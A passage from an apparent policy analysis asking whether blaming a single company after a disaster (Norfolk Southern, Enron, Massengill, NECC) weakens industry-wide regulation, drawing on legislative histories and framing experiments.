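The other large railroads had practical reasons not to blame Norfolk Southern. It belongs to their trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR). The large railroads also regularly exchange cars, so a rival that called Norfolk Southern's equipment dangerous would have been criticizing cars it also pulled. Union Pacific has been trying to buy Norfolk Southern since July 2025, so it has had little to gain from describing the company as uniquely unsafe.

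The people who blamed Norfolk Southern most fiercely wanted rules for every railroad. Vance, the leading Republican sponsor of the Railway Safety Act, said in June 2024 that the derailment had resulted from "a series of errors made by Norfolk Southern and its contractors". In the American Principles Project's *Support the Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), a group of conservative supporters asked legislators whether they should "do the bidding of an industry that has failed to police itself". The group blamed the industry rather than one company, but it supported essentially the same law as Vance.

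East Palestine is therefore weak evidence for displacement, even though the outcome fits, since the company paid and the bill did not become law. The settlements may still have made the public less angry and eased the pressure on senators, without any senator mentioning it. But then the bill should have lost support after Norfolk Southern paid, and instead it won more Republican votes in a House committee in 2026 than it had in a Senate committee in 2023. The two committees aren't directly comparable, and Trump's endorsement probably explains much of the difference. Still, the bill's progress seems to have depended on its cost, the crew requirement and who controlled the Senate's agenda, all of which would have mattered just as much if the public had blamed every railroad.

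### Rules made without Congress

Federal agencies issued several industry-wide rules in 2024. In January, the Federal Railroad Administration required railroads to provide emergency breathing equipment to crews on trains carrying certain toxic materials. In April, it required at least two crew members on most freight trains. In June, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration required railroads to keep electronic records of the hazardous materials on every train and send them to emergency responders after an accident.

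These reforms were under way before the East Palestine derailment. Congress had ordered the breathing equipment in 2008 and the electronic records in 2015. The FRA had proposed the crew rule in July 2022, seven months before the derailment, having proposed an earlier version in 2016 and withdrawn it in 2019. The derailment may have sped up the agencies' work, but the rules aren't evidence that it created new pressure in the way that Macondo evidently did for the cementing and pressure-test rules.

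The crew rule was probably still in force in May 2026, since the National Taxpayers Union's coalition didn't mention a repeal when it attacked the evidence for the rule that month. A future administration could withdraw the rule, as the FRA withdrew its predecessor. Duffy asked Congress to pass the Railway Safety Act, which would instead put two-person crews into statute. But the FRA has apparently still not set a standard for bearing detectors, the recommendation most directly related to the derailment.

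Norfolk Southern has changed more than the federal rules have. In July 2024 it endorsed the safety board's policy recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After scathing NTSB hearing, Norfolk Southern pledges to improve safety*. The company now says it has fulfilled every new recommendation the board issued to it, and cites a January 2026 letter in which the board praised its progress. Other railroads have promised more detectors and better training for first responders, but they can still choose their own detector thresholds.

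## Enron, Massengill and NECC: one company blamed, new law for all

In each of the four cases so far, Congress has not passed the industry-wide law that reformers or regulators wanted. It has passed such laws after other disasters, including some that one company plainly caused. Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

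In three American cases, the misconduct was so obvious that anyone could have blamed a single company and stopped there. The energy company Enron hid its debts, the drug maker S. E. Massengill sold poison as medicine, and the New England Compounding Center (NECC) shipped injections contaminated with fungus. These cases show how Congress passed general laws even when there was an obvious culprit. They can't show how often such laws pass, because they were picked because a law passed. NECC also suggests that blaming one company can weaken a law without stopping it.

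### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, based in Houston, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. It had overstated its profits for years and kept debts off its books by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen staff then shredded documents about them. Opponents of a new law could argue that the two companies were exceptions and that prosecuting them was enough.

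The industry-wide explanation was mostly about auditors. An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of its shareholders, but the company pays the auditor. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an auditor who challenged the accounts put both fees at risk. The other big accounting firms also sold consulting to companies they audited, and the profession largely regulated itself.

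The House acted first, passing a bill by Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, on 24 April 2002 (Jickling, 2002, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*). Oxley's bill left many details of supervising auditors to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted Congress to create a strong oversight board itself and to stop auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. He postponed a committee vote in May because he didn't have enough Republican support.

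Sarbanes was chairman partly by luck. In 2001 a Republican senator left his party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. As the SEC Historical Society points out, Phil Gramm of Texas therefore lost the chairmanship and control of the committee's agenda at a crucial moment. Gramm strongly supported deregulation, and his wife sat on Enron's board.

| Date in 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The House passes Oxley's bill |
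| 15 June | A jury convicts Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice |
| 18 June | The Senate Banking Committee approves Sarbanes's bill, 17 to 4 |
| 25 June | WorldCom admits that it misreported $3.8 billion of expenses |
| 8 July | The Senate begins its debate |
| 15 July | The Senate passes the bill, 97 to 0 |
| 25 July | Both chambers approve the final text |
| 30 July | President Bush signs the Sarbanes–Oxley Act |

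Sarbanes's committee approved the bill 17 to 4 a week before the telephone company WorldCom made its admission, so the dates don't quite fit the common view that WorldCom rescued a stalled bill. Six of the committee's ten Republicans voted with Sarbanes, who reminded senators of the result when he opened the debate (*Congressional Record*, 2002). The day after the admission, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in a headline that accounting reform had received a "big lift" (listed in the notes to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*).

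Some law was therefore likely before anyone outside WorldCom knew about its accounts. The WorldCom scandal made the law stricter and won it more votes. In late June the Senate bill was still competing with a milder bill that the House had passed and an oversight board that the SEC had proposed on 20 June. Normally the result would have been a compromise, but the negotiators kept most of the Senate bill. The House approved the final version by 423 votes to 3, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854* (2002) records, and the Senate by 99 to 0.

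WorldCom was harder than Enron to dismiss as an oddity. It was in a different industry, and its method was crude. It recorded routine payments for the use of other companies' lines as investments in equipment, which spread the cost over many years and made its profits look larger. People didn't need to understand anything as complicated as Enron's partnerships to see that an auditor should have caught this.

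Andersen, which a jury had just convicted, had also audited WorldCom, so opponents of the bill could have blamed Andersen alone instead of Enron. But clients of the other big accounting firms were in trouble too. Adelphia, a cable company audited by Deloitte, had disclosed billions in hidden loans to its founding family, and Xerox, audited by KPMG, had overstated its revenue. In a July speech in the Congressional Record, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan said that events of the previous 18 months had shaken public belief in the accounts of major American corporations, "beginning with the precipitous fall of Enron". WorldCom was nearer the fifth failure in that series than the second, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the others.

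Enforcement didn't block reform. The committee voted three days after the conviction of Andersen, the most obvious culprit. On 9 July, with the Senate debate under way, President Bush set up a task force on corporate fraud and asked Congress to double the maximum prison sentence for mail and wire fraud to ten years. Senators could have accepted the longer sentences and dropped the oversight board, but they kept the board and added tougher penalties to the bill. The final act raised that maximum to twenty years. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, by which time the firm had collapsed and the oversight board was inspecting its former rivals.

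Romano (2005) gives a rival explanation in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. She describes the act as emergency legislation that Congress passed while share prices were plunging, the media were in a frenzy and midterm elections were a few months away. She also argues that several of its requirements, such as the ban on company loans to executives, had little support from research, and that reformers had been promoting many of the requirements for years. The SEC Historical Society disagrees that the act was hastily put together, and Sarbanes had held ten hearings before he had a bill.

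Why the act passed matters more here than whether it was any good. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about a fifth of its value between 5 and 23 July, but well over half of that loss came after the Senate voted 97 to 0. The fall may have hurried the final negotiations, but it can't be the main reason for the Senate's vote.

The midterm election probably explains why nobody wanted to oppose the bill once WorldCom was in the news. It can't explain what changed in June, because senators already knew the election date in May, when Sarbanes was short of votes. 2010 was also a midterm year, yet the Senate gave up on the drilling bill three months before polling day. A bigger difference may be how widely the losses were spread. About half of American families owned shares in 2002, directly or through retirement accounts, so every senator had constituents who had lost money,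 whereas few senators represent many coal miners.

The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002) notes that some people called the act the most far-reaching securities law since the 1930s. The act applies to all companies with shares traded on American markets and to their auditors, including those that had never misreported anything.

### Massengill and the word "elixir"

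In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was very effective against streptococcal infections. Harold Cole Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was safe. Starting in early September, Massengill sent out 633 shipments of the mixture, which it called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

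Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Patients were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain, and many of the dead were children who had gone to a doctor with a sore throat. The estimated death toll rose as officials traced more patients, from 73 confirmed by December 1937 to 105 in Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the remaining elixir, and with other agencies they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

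Massengill was an easy company to blame. In November TIME's *Medicine* column quoted a federal agent who was amazed that the company had no testing facilities. Its staff, he said, "just throw drugs together, and if they don't explode they are placed on sale". The rest of the trade had reason to blame it too. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that pharmacists' trade magazines blamed either doctors or manufacturers. One, *The Apothecary*, said there was no excuse for using diethylene glycol except to gain an advantage over competitors.

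Watkins killed himself, and Samuel Evans Massengill, the owner, regretted the deaths but denied that his company was responsible. He said it had been meeting a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the results. He kept suggesting to customers that the sulfanilamide might be to blame, even after pathologists working for the FDA had traced the deaths to the diethylene glycol. TIME's *Medicine* column reported in December that Bristol's Chamber of Commerce had defended him as a man of "enviable reputation" and that the local medical society had passed a vote of confidence.

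Massengill's defence was morally weak, but he was mostly right about federal law. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 didn't require companies to test drugs before selling them, and didn't ban drugs for being dangerous. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, recounts that Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the 1906 act, had expected his staff to find violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then comply. That plan doesn't work against a company that has poisoned its customers without violating the act.

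The FDA could intervene only because the product's label was false. Strictly speaking, an elixir contains alcohol, and Massengill's didn't. The agency made 25 seizures on that basis. Ballentine points out that if the company had called the product a solution, the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

Prosecutors also had few charges available. Massengill pleaded guilty in Tennessee to mislabelling the drug and paid a fine of $16,800, according to TIME's *Medicine* (1938). The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records another guilty plea, apparently in a separate case, with a fine of $9,300. Together, the fines came to about $250 for each death. The second plea covered adulteration as well as misbranding. But adulteration under the 1906 act meant that a drug's strength, quality or purity fell short of an official standard or of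 the seller's own claims, so a company could still legally sell a poison if it was pure and accurately labelled.

Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Tragedy* (2005) rightly objects to the claim that poisoning people was legal in 1937. It points out that there was no federal law against rape either, and that victims' families successfully sued Massengill under the ordinary law of negligence and injury. By October 1938 they had collected more than $150,000. But these lawsuits came after the deaths, and they wouldn't have let an inspector take a bottle out of a drugstore. The blog also argues that vivid disasters lead people to demand regulation whose harms, such as delays to useful drugs, are harder to see. That may be true, and it would help explain why the law passed.

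Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, kept people from treating Massengill as the whole problem. He called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial". He reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed or blinded people and was still doing so, and that cinchophen, a common treatment for rheumatism, had caused deaths from liver damage. He said more such cases would follow because manufacturers were releasing barely tested drugs almost daily. Campbell had an interest in saying this, since he had been pressing for a stronger law for years. He needed only to point out that the law would treat the next company the same way, without defending Massengill or showing that other companies were as careless.

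A new food and drug law was already before Congress when the deaths from Massengill's elixir began. The fullest account is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill. Royal Copeland, a senator from New York and a former health commissioner, had introduced it on 12 June 1933, and apple growers, patent medicine makers and publishers who depended on advertising had fought it ever since. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, but the House hadn't acted on it.

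Congress responded quickly to the deaths. The Senate requested the US Secretary of Agriculture's report, *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938), on 16 November 1937, about five weeks after doctors in Tulsa had raised the alarm, and the House requested it two days later. Copeland then introduced a short bill to ban any drug that experts didn't generally recognise as safe, unless the government had first found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate. The House put similar language into the larger bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June.

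Cavers thought the poisonings might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have given the FDA a sound reason to seize the elixir once people started dying, but they didn't require anyone to show that a new drug was safe before it went on sale. The disaster exposed this gap, which the reformers had missed, and they already had a bill they could use to close it.

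Historians disagree a little about whether the disaster also saved the rest of the bill. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, says public outcry propelled the whole bill through Congress. Cavers credits the disaster only with the new-drug provision, and says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. In his view, even opponents expected one and wanted to make it as mild as possible without alarming their customers. He also complained that hardly any newspaper covered the bill and that most Americans never knew about it, so few of the people outraged about the drug can have been demanding a particular statute.

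The history of the apple growers' amendment supports Cavers. The growers had long disliked federal limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Months after the poisonings, they persuaded a House committee to add a procedure that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a food and drug regulation across the country. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote that keeping the 1906 act would be better than accepting this. The House passed it anyway, and negotiators softened it only in the final talks. A hundred deaths were enough to get a new rule for drugs, but they didn't make Congress more willing to resist the apple growers.

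### NECC and the optional register

Compounding means mixing a drug to order, for instance to leave out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. American states license the pharmacies that do it, while the FDA regulates drug manufacturers. NECC, in Framingham, Massachusetts, had a pharmacy licence but made drugs in bulk and shipped them around the country. In 2012 three lots of its steroid injections, mostly for back pain, contained fungus. About 750 people in 20 states fell ill with meningitis and other infections, and 64 of them had died by the time Congress passed a law, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Drug Quality and Security Act Signed Into Law* (2013).

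NECC had broken existing law, and regulators had known about it for years. State rules required a prescription for each patient, and the company got around them partly by inventing patient names. In 2006, the FDA warned NECC in a letter that it was behaving like a manufacturer. The Massachusetts pharmacy board settled an earlier case against NECC that same year without shutting the company down.

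In November 2012 an oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked FDA head Margaret Hamburg why the agency hadn't done more. The subcommittee's chairman, Cliff Stearns, had concluded two years earlier that BP had recklessly ignored adequate safety measures. Hamburg said the agency's legal authority over compounders was limited and unclear. Republicans replied that the FDA had claimed that authority in its own letter and then failed to use it. They had made the same argument about the inspectors who oversaw Massey.

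The FDA was unduly timid about NECC, but its legal problem was real. A company that makes drugs in bulk without prescriptions is a manufacturer under federal law, and selling unapproved drugs was already illegal. However, Congress wrote a special section for compounding pharmacies in 1997, the Supreme Court struck down part of it in 2002, and appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest survived. A company in one part of the country could therefore challenge an inspection that would have been routine in another. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Congress Revises Rules for Drug Compounding and Supply-Chain Security*, a decade of such rulings had undermined the FDA's authority.

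NECC wasn't a complete outlier either. In early 2013 the FDA inspected about thirty other compounders that made sterile drugs and found problems at nearly all of them. While Congress was working on a bill, contaminated injections from compounders in Tennessee and Texas made more patients ill.

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act by voice vote in both chambers, and President Obama signed it on 27 November 2013. It clarified the FDA's power over compounding pharmacies and created a category, the outsourcing facility, for companies that compound sterile drugs in bulk. An outsourcing facility must pay fees, report injuries to patients and accept FDA inspections and quality standards. But a company joins the category only if it "elects to register", according to the FDA's *Text of Compounding Quality Act*.

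In May 2013 the Senate health committee approved a stricter version of the bill, which would have required large compounders of sterile drugs to register. Members of the House preferred a voluntary scheme, and the final act made registration voluntary. The trade magazine MM&M called this the law's chief weakness, because a rogue company could stay hidden until it had injured somebody. In Retinal Physician's *Drug Quality and Security Act Addresses Compounding Pharmacies*, the health lawyer Kevin Outterson called the provision "troublingly watered-down".

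Registration is voluntary, but large compounders have reasons to register. It exempts them from the requirement to get FDA approval for each drug. A large compounder that doesn't register must by law either limit itself to individual prescriptions or meet all the rules for a manufacturer. Supporters also relied on pressure from customers. McGuireWoods' *Drug Quality and Security Act* (2013) reports analysts' argument that hospitals would insist on buying from registered companies, so the large compounders would have to register. Within six months, 42 had registered.

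Both arguments work best for companies that want to be respectable. A hospital with a careful purchasing department will ask about registration, but a clinic looking for the cheapest injection may not. A company like NECC, which was already pretending to be an ordinary pharmacy, could continue to do so. Pharmaceutical Technology complained that the act fell far short of giving the FDA the means to identify such companies. A compulsory register wouldn't have made a dishonest company sign up either, but failure to register would have been a simple offence to prove, whereas under the act an inspector still has to show what the company is making and for whom.

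The voluntary scheme makes sense only if one assumes that existing law already forbade what NECC did. Someone who believed that would see little need for a compulsory register and might reasonably offer compounders a legal way to do business instead. The argument that NECC broke the law while regulators were negligent therefore probably helped to weaken the act, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Compounding pharmacists had lobbied against federal control for years, and in 2007 their objections helped stop a Senate draft with similar aims. Many Republicans also wanted to leave pharmacies to the states, and would have wanted this regardless of what NECC did.

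The second half of the act set up a national system for tracing prescription drugs through the supply chain. Large drug makers and wholesalers had asked for one because California was about to impose its own rules. Their support brought the bill backers who had little interest in compounding, and may help explain why nobody demanded a recorded vote.

The prosecutions came too late to affect the bill. A grand jury indicted 14 people connected with NECC in December 2014, a year after the act passed. Juries convicted Barry Cadden, who ran the company, and Glenn Chin, its supervising pharmacist, of racketeering and fraud, but not of murder. Cadden's federal sentence ended up at 14.5 years and Chin's at 10.5. In 2024 both pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter in Michigan, where some of the patients had died.

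### What the failed bills lacked

Having a bill already drafted doesn't reliably lead to a new law after a disaster. Congress had one before the poisonings of 1937 and before WorldCom's admission. But the House had also passed a mine safety bill two years before Upper Big Branch, and the self-driving bill was waiting for a Senate vote when Elaine Herzberg died. Neither became law. A finished bill lets legislators act before public attention fades, but the people who were already blocking it can still do so.

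A second failure seems to matter more, as long as it happens at a different company. WorldCom made it hard to believe that only Enron had misled investors, and contaminated drugs from Tennessee and Texas similarly made it hard to see NECC as the only offender. Two disasters in Massey's own mines only made the company look more unusual. The Montara blowout happened eight months before Macondo, but it was off Australia, and few members of Congress had heard of it. No other company had a disaster like Massengill's in 1937, so Campbell used older cases of harm from other drugs.

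The legal gap was clearest in 1937, and it was visible while the drug bill was still pending, because the FDA had to rest its case against Massengill on the word "elixir" within weeks of the first deaths. In the Massey case, the comparable gap was the one-year maximum sentence. The public saw what that meant only when a judge sentenced Don Blankenship in 2016, more than five years after the House voted down the mine safety bill.

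It also mattered who could close the gap in the rules. After Macondo the Interior Department could write the missing drilling rules itself, which left less for Congress to do. The FDA had no such power in 1937, so requiring manufacturers to test new drugs took a statute. In 2013 members of Congress couldn't agree on whether there was a gap, and the law they passed let large compounders decide whether to register.

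## What experiments and data show about blame, scandal and regulation

We can't observe what Congress would have done in 2010 if it had blamed every coal company instead of Massey. Experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale by giving comparable groups different accounts of a scandal and asking each group what the government should do. Researchers have also assembled long records of scandals and laws, which include scandals that led to no law as well as those people remember because a law followed.

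### One case or a general pattern

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran the best-known experiments on this kind of framing and published them in 1991 in *Is Anyone Responsible?* He compared episodic television news reports, which present a problem through a particular person or event, with thematic reports, which present it through general conditions. Viewers of an episodic report on poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible for it, while viewers of a thematic report more often held society or the government responsible. The effect was stronger for some issues than for others.

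By analogy, coverage of one company's disaster should lead people to blame that company and overlook its industry. Even if it does, that doesn't show which policies they will support. Viewers who blame a poor man for his poverty have a reason to oppose spending money on him, but blaming a bank for cheating its customers gives them no similar reason to oppose bank regulation, and they may well want more of it.

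In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested what people want after reading about a corporate scandal. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They later gave about 17,500 of them a mock news article each. A control group read ordinary business news about a retailer. Most of the others read about a real scandal at one named bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Deutsche Bank in Germany. All five versions of the scandal article raised support for regulating banks compared with the retailer article.

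| Version of the article | What it added to the basic story | Rise in support (on a scale from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scandal | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Left-wing party | A left-wing party's views on the scandal | 0.10 |
| Right-wing party | A right-wing party's views on the scandal | 0.13 |
| Capture | How banks gain influence over regulators and politicians | 0.12 |
| Victim | The experience of one victim | 0.11 |

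The victim article is a version of Iyengar's episodic news, and the capture article is about the structural problem behind the scandal. Support for regulation differed by 0.01 between the two, which could easily be chance. If a story about one victim of one bank made readers think the problem was isolated, the capture article should have raised support noticeably more.

The effects were small, at 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, and varied by country. In Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the combined effect of the five versions was too small to distinguish from zero. Later in 2020 the researchers repeated the capture version with a different bank in each country, and the average effect fell to 0.06. This time it appeared in the United Kingdom but not in Germany or the United States. Culpepper and colleagues partly attributed the American result to the election campaign.

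Switzerland was the only country where the capture article had no clear effect in either round. The Swiss also trusted big banks more. On a scale from 1 to 9, their most common answer was 5, compared with 1 in the other five countries. People who already distrust an industry may take one company's scandal as confirmation, while people who trust the industry may find it easier to treat the company as an exception. That would make displacement more likely in a well-regarded industry, though one country is weak evidence for this.

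The way the researchers measured support is a bigger problem for testing displacement. They combined reactions to six statements into one score. One statement was that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, and another concerned the power to punish banks that take advantage of consumers. The rest were closer to general rules, such as those on bonuses or on regulators who go to work for banks. If displacement occurred, readers would want more punishment but no more rules than before, and a combined score can't rule that out. However, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so most of them don't seem to have thought of punishment and regulation as alternatives.

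No version of the article said that other banks behaved well, or that a court had already punished this one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of news about one company, not the effect of claiming that only that company was at fault. News that the bank had been punished might have changed the result. Anger accounted for part of the effect, according to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. If a conviction made people less angry, it could also make them less interested in regulation.

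### When a cheap remedy competes with a costly one

Studies, mostly of climate policy, have tested whether an easy remedy reduces people's interest in a more demanding one. Raimi (2022) reviews this work and says many researchers have shown that efforts to change people's behaviour can reduce support for climate policy.

Six experiments published in 2019 come closest to testing displacement. They paired a carbon tax with a "nudge" under which electricity companies would enrol households in a green energy plan by default but let them opt out. In the first experiment, 201 online participants imagined they were policymakers. When the only options were a tax of $40 a ton or nothing, 70 per cent chose the tax. Only 55 per cent chose it when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

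The second experiment repeated this with 800 people and found smaller drops, which may have been due to chance. In the third, support for the carbon tax fell from 45 per cent to 26 per cent. That experiment also included a nudge for retirement savings, which made no difference to support for the tax. Participants gave up the tax only when the cheaper policy dealt with the same problem, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once doesn't by itself explain the drop.

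The effect also appeared among people with expertise. The fifth experiment tested 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. When they considered the tax first, 76 per cent supported it, but when they considered the nudge first, 59 per cent supported the tax. In the fourth experiment, which used the same method with ordinary participants, considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

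Prosecuting a company resembles the nudge in that it costs the public almost nothing and appears to address the same problem as a new law. Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. People could overrate a prosecution in the same way, particularly if it sent a famous executive to prison.

But the carbon tax would have raised the participants' own bills, which gave them a reason to prefer an alternative. Most people would never notice the cost of a mine safety law, so they have less reason to look for a way out. Members of Congress with mines in their districts do have such a reason, so the experiments may apply better to legislators than to voters. Punishment also serves a purpose that the nudge doesn't, which is to give wrongdoers what they deserve. Seeing a chief executive go to prison therefore doesn't have to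 weaken someone's desire for a law that would prevent the next explosion.

The choices were also hypothetical, and the experimenters acknowledged that they didn't know how much of the effect would survive a real legislative process. Their results make displacement more believable but don't establish that people treat punishment as a substitute for a law. In a direct test, researchers would describe the same mine explosion to all participants, tell half of them that the company's chief executive had gone to prison, and then ask everyone whether they supported a law for all mines.

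The last experiment also suggested a way to prevent the loss of support. When participants first learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge without that information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Raimi advises campaigners to say accurately how much a small measure achieves and to present it as a step towards a larger goal.

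### Scandals and laws over two centuries

*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) provides the broadest historical evidence. The researchers searched newspapers, legal sources and earlier research for 26 countries, starting as early as 1800 and ending in 2015. They found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 regulations, mostly about accounting and investor protection. They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation, accounting for each country's existing level of regulatory activity, income and inflation.

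Scandals made new regulation slightly more likely. Going from no scandals to at least one in each of the three years raised the likelihood by about 6 per cent. Recent regulation raised it by 13 per cent, so a country's record of regulating predicted new rules better than its scandals did. When the researchers looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules, the link between them mostly disappeared.

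Hail and colleagues also found that the link depended on time and place. It was significant from 1946 to 1970 but not before or after, and in emerging markets but not in developed ones. The BP, Massey, Uber and Norfolk Southern disasters all happened in a developed market after 1970, so the link was not significant for either their period or their type of market. Sarbanes–Oxley, perhaps the most famous law to follow a corporate scandal, was not typical of its time.

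The lack of a link between scandals and regulation after 1970 may be partly a statistical problem. Scandals became so common that the United Kingdom had only six years without one to use for comparison. Regulators may also have started to react faster, or to regulate continuously without waiting for a scandal.

Hail and colleagues also found that regulation tended to precede scandals. Companies may move their misconduct to areas a new rule doesn't cover, or the rule may turn accepted behaviour into an offence. For example, some companies had regarded bribes to foreign officials as a normal business expense before the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made them a crime that regulators could pursue.

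These data are weak evidence about displacement in either direction. The researchers counted scandals and rules but didn't record whether the public blamed one company or the whole industry, or whether anyone went to prison. Some of the scandals involved hundreds of companies. The researchers also left out safety disasters, which kill people and often come under a specialised regulator. Still, in the results for all countries together, regulation became more likely after scandals or didn't clearly change. It should have become less likely if scandals routinely used up the pressure for new rules.

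### Goldman Sachs as the face of finance

The Congress that failed to pass the drilling and mine safety bills did pass the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the broadest reform of American finance since the Great Depression. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that congressional hearings gave journalists a clear story about how the investment bank Goldman Sachs had made money during the financial crisis. The bank and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became "the face of finance". According to Culpepper and colleagues, the coverage led Republican opponents to stop blocking the bill.

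Goldman was singled out as much as BP was that spring. BP's rivals called BP an exception, but people who saw Goldman as typical of finance took its conduct as an example of what was wrong with banks in general. Focusing on one company can therefore help an industry-wide law pass if people think the company is typical. It is harder to say how much the hearings helped, because people had already lost their homes and jobs in the crisis, and large parts of the financial industry had needed rescuing. Dodd–Frank might have passed without the hearings, perhaps in a weaker form.

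Culpepper and Lee make the wider argument in their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*. Culpepper told the Kellogg Institute that scandals reveal a latent desire for economic regulation, meaning that many people already want stricter rules but seldom think about them until a scandal puts the subject in the news. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the book's cases include Samsung in South Korea, Cambridge Analytica in Britain and contaminated powdered milk in France.

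Volkswagen is probably the closest case to the one-firm explanation. In 2015 investigators exposed its use of devices that cheated American emissions tests, and the company faced both criminal prosecutions and billions in fines, mostly in the United States. Culpepper and colleagues also credit the scandal with helping the European Union adopt its New Deal for Consumers in 2018, which strengthened consumer protection well beyond car makers.

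Karpf, who reviewed the book favourably, summarises its thesis as applying particularly to scandals that don't fit existing party divisions. Banking often falls outside those divisions. Culpepper and Lee, in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, report a 2018 survey in which Australians' party loyalties had no significant relationship with their views on financial regulation. A series of banking scandals had led the Australian government to set up a royal commission the year before.

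American climate policy doesn't meet the condition, because most people have already chosen a side. Prospect's review of the book adds the example of cryptocurrency, where the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, could have started a drive for regulation in 2022, but Americans never agreed on what the scandal meant. Without that agreement, there was no agreed problem for a law to fix, so reform failed for a different reason than displacement.

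Bipartisan support doesn't guarantee reform either. The Railway Safety Act had sponsors from both parties and still stalled in the Senate. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a podcast interview with both authors, opens by describing public concern as having a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States. Case studies of successful reforms have the same weakness as the Enron and Massengill examples, since researchers tend to choose scandals that changed something.

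### Rivals with a shared reputation

Other companies in an industry can influence whether the public sees a disaster as typical. Most people couldn't name the safety differences between two chemical companies, so an accident at one can damage the other's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King treat this shared reputation as a commons, a resource that many people use and any of them can spoil, like a shared pasture.

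After an accident, a company with a good safety record can protect itself by persuading people that it is different from the company responsible. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil did this after the Macondo blowout, and John Krafcik of Waymo did it after the Tempe crash. Companies can instead raise standards together, which makes the next accident less likely and gives the industry evidence of improvement to show its critics. This costs more and takes longer, but it makes sense if the public won't believe that the companies differ.

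In 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Lenox (2004) says in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that members hoped voluntary work on safety and the environment would improve the industry's reputation. Barnett and King used data on American chemical companies to measure how much an accident at one company harmed others. This harm increased after the industry's crisis and decreased after Responsible Care began.

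Responsible Care therefore seems to have protected its members' reputations, a benefit an industry could also get from good public relations without preventing accidents. Andrew King, one of the two researchers, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes depend on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. He adds that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance.

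If King is right, displacement could weaken companies' voluntary promises as well as stop a bill. Companies promise to improve partly because they fear a law. If lawmakers lose interest once one company has taken the blame, the others have less reason to keep their promises. The large railroads agreed on a common alarm threshold for hot bearings in March 2023, the month the Railway Safety Act was introduced. They may have had other reasons too, but such an agreement is easier to abandon when nobody is threatening to replace it with a rule.

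Companies can combine the two strategies. In 2010 Chevron's chief executive criticised the design of BP's well and also promised to accept new standards.

### One press release and 210 inspections

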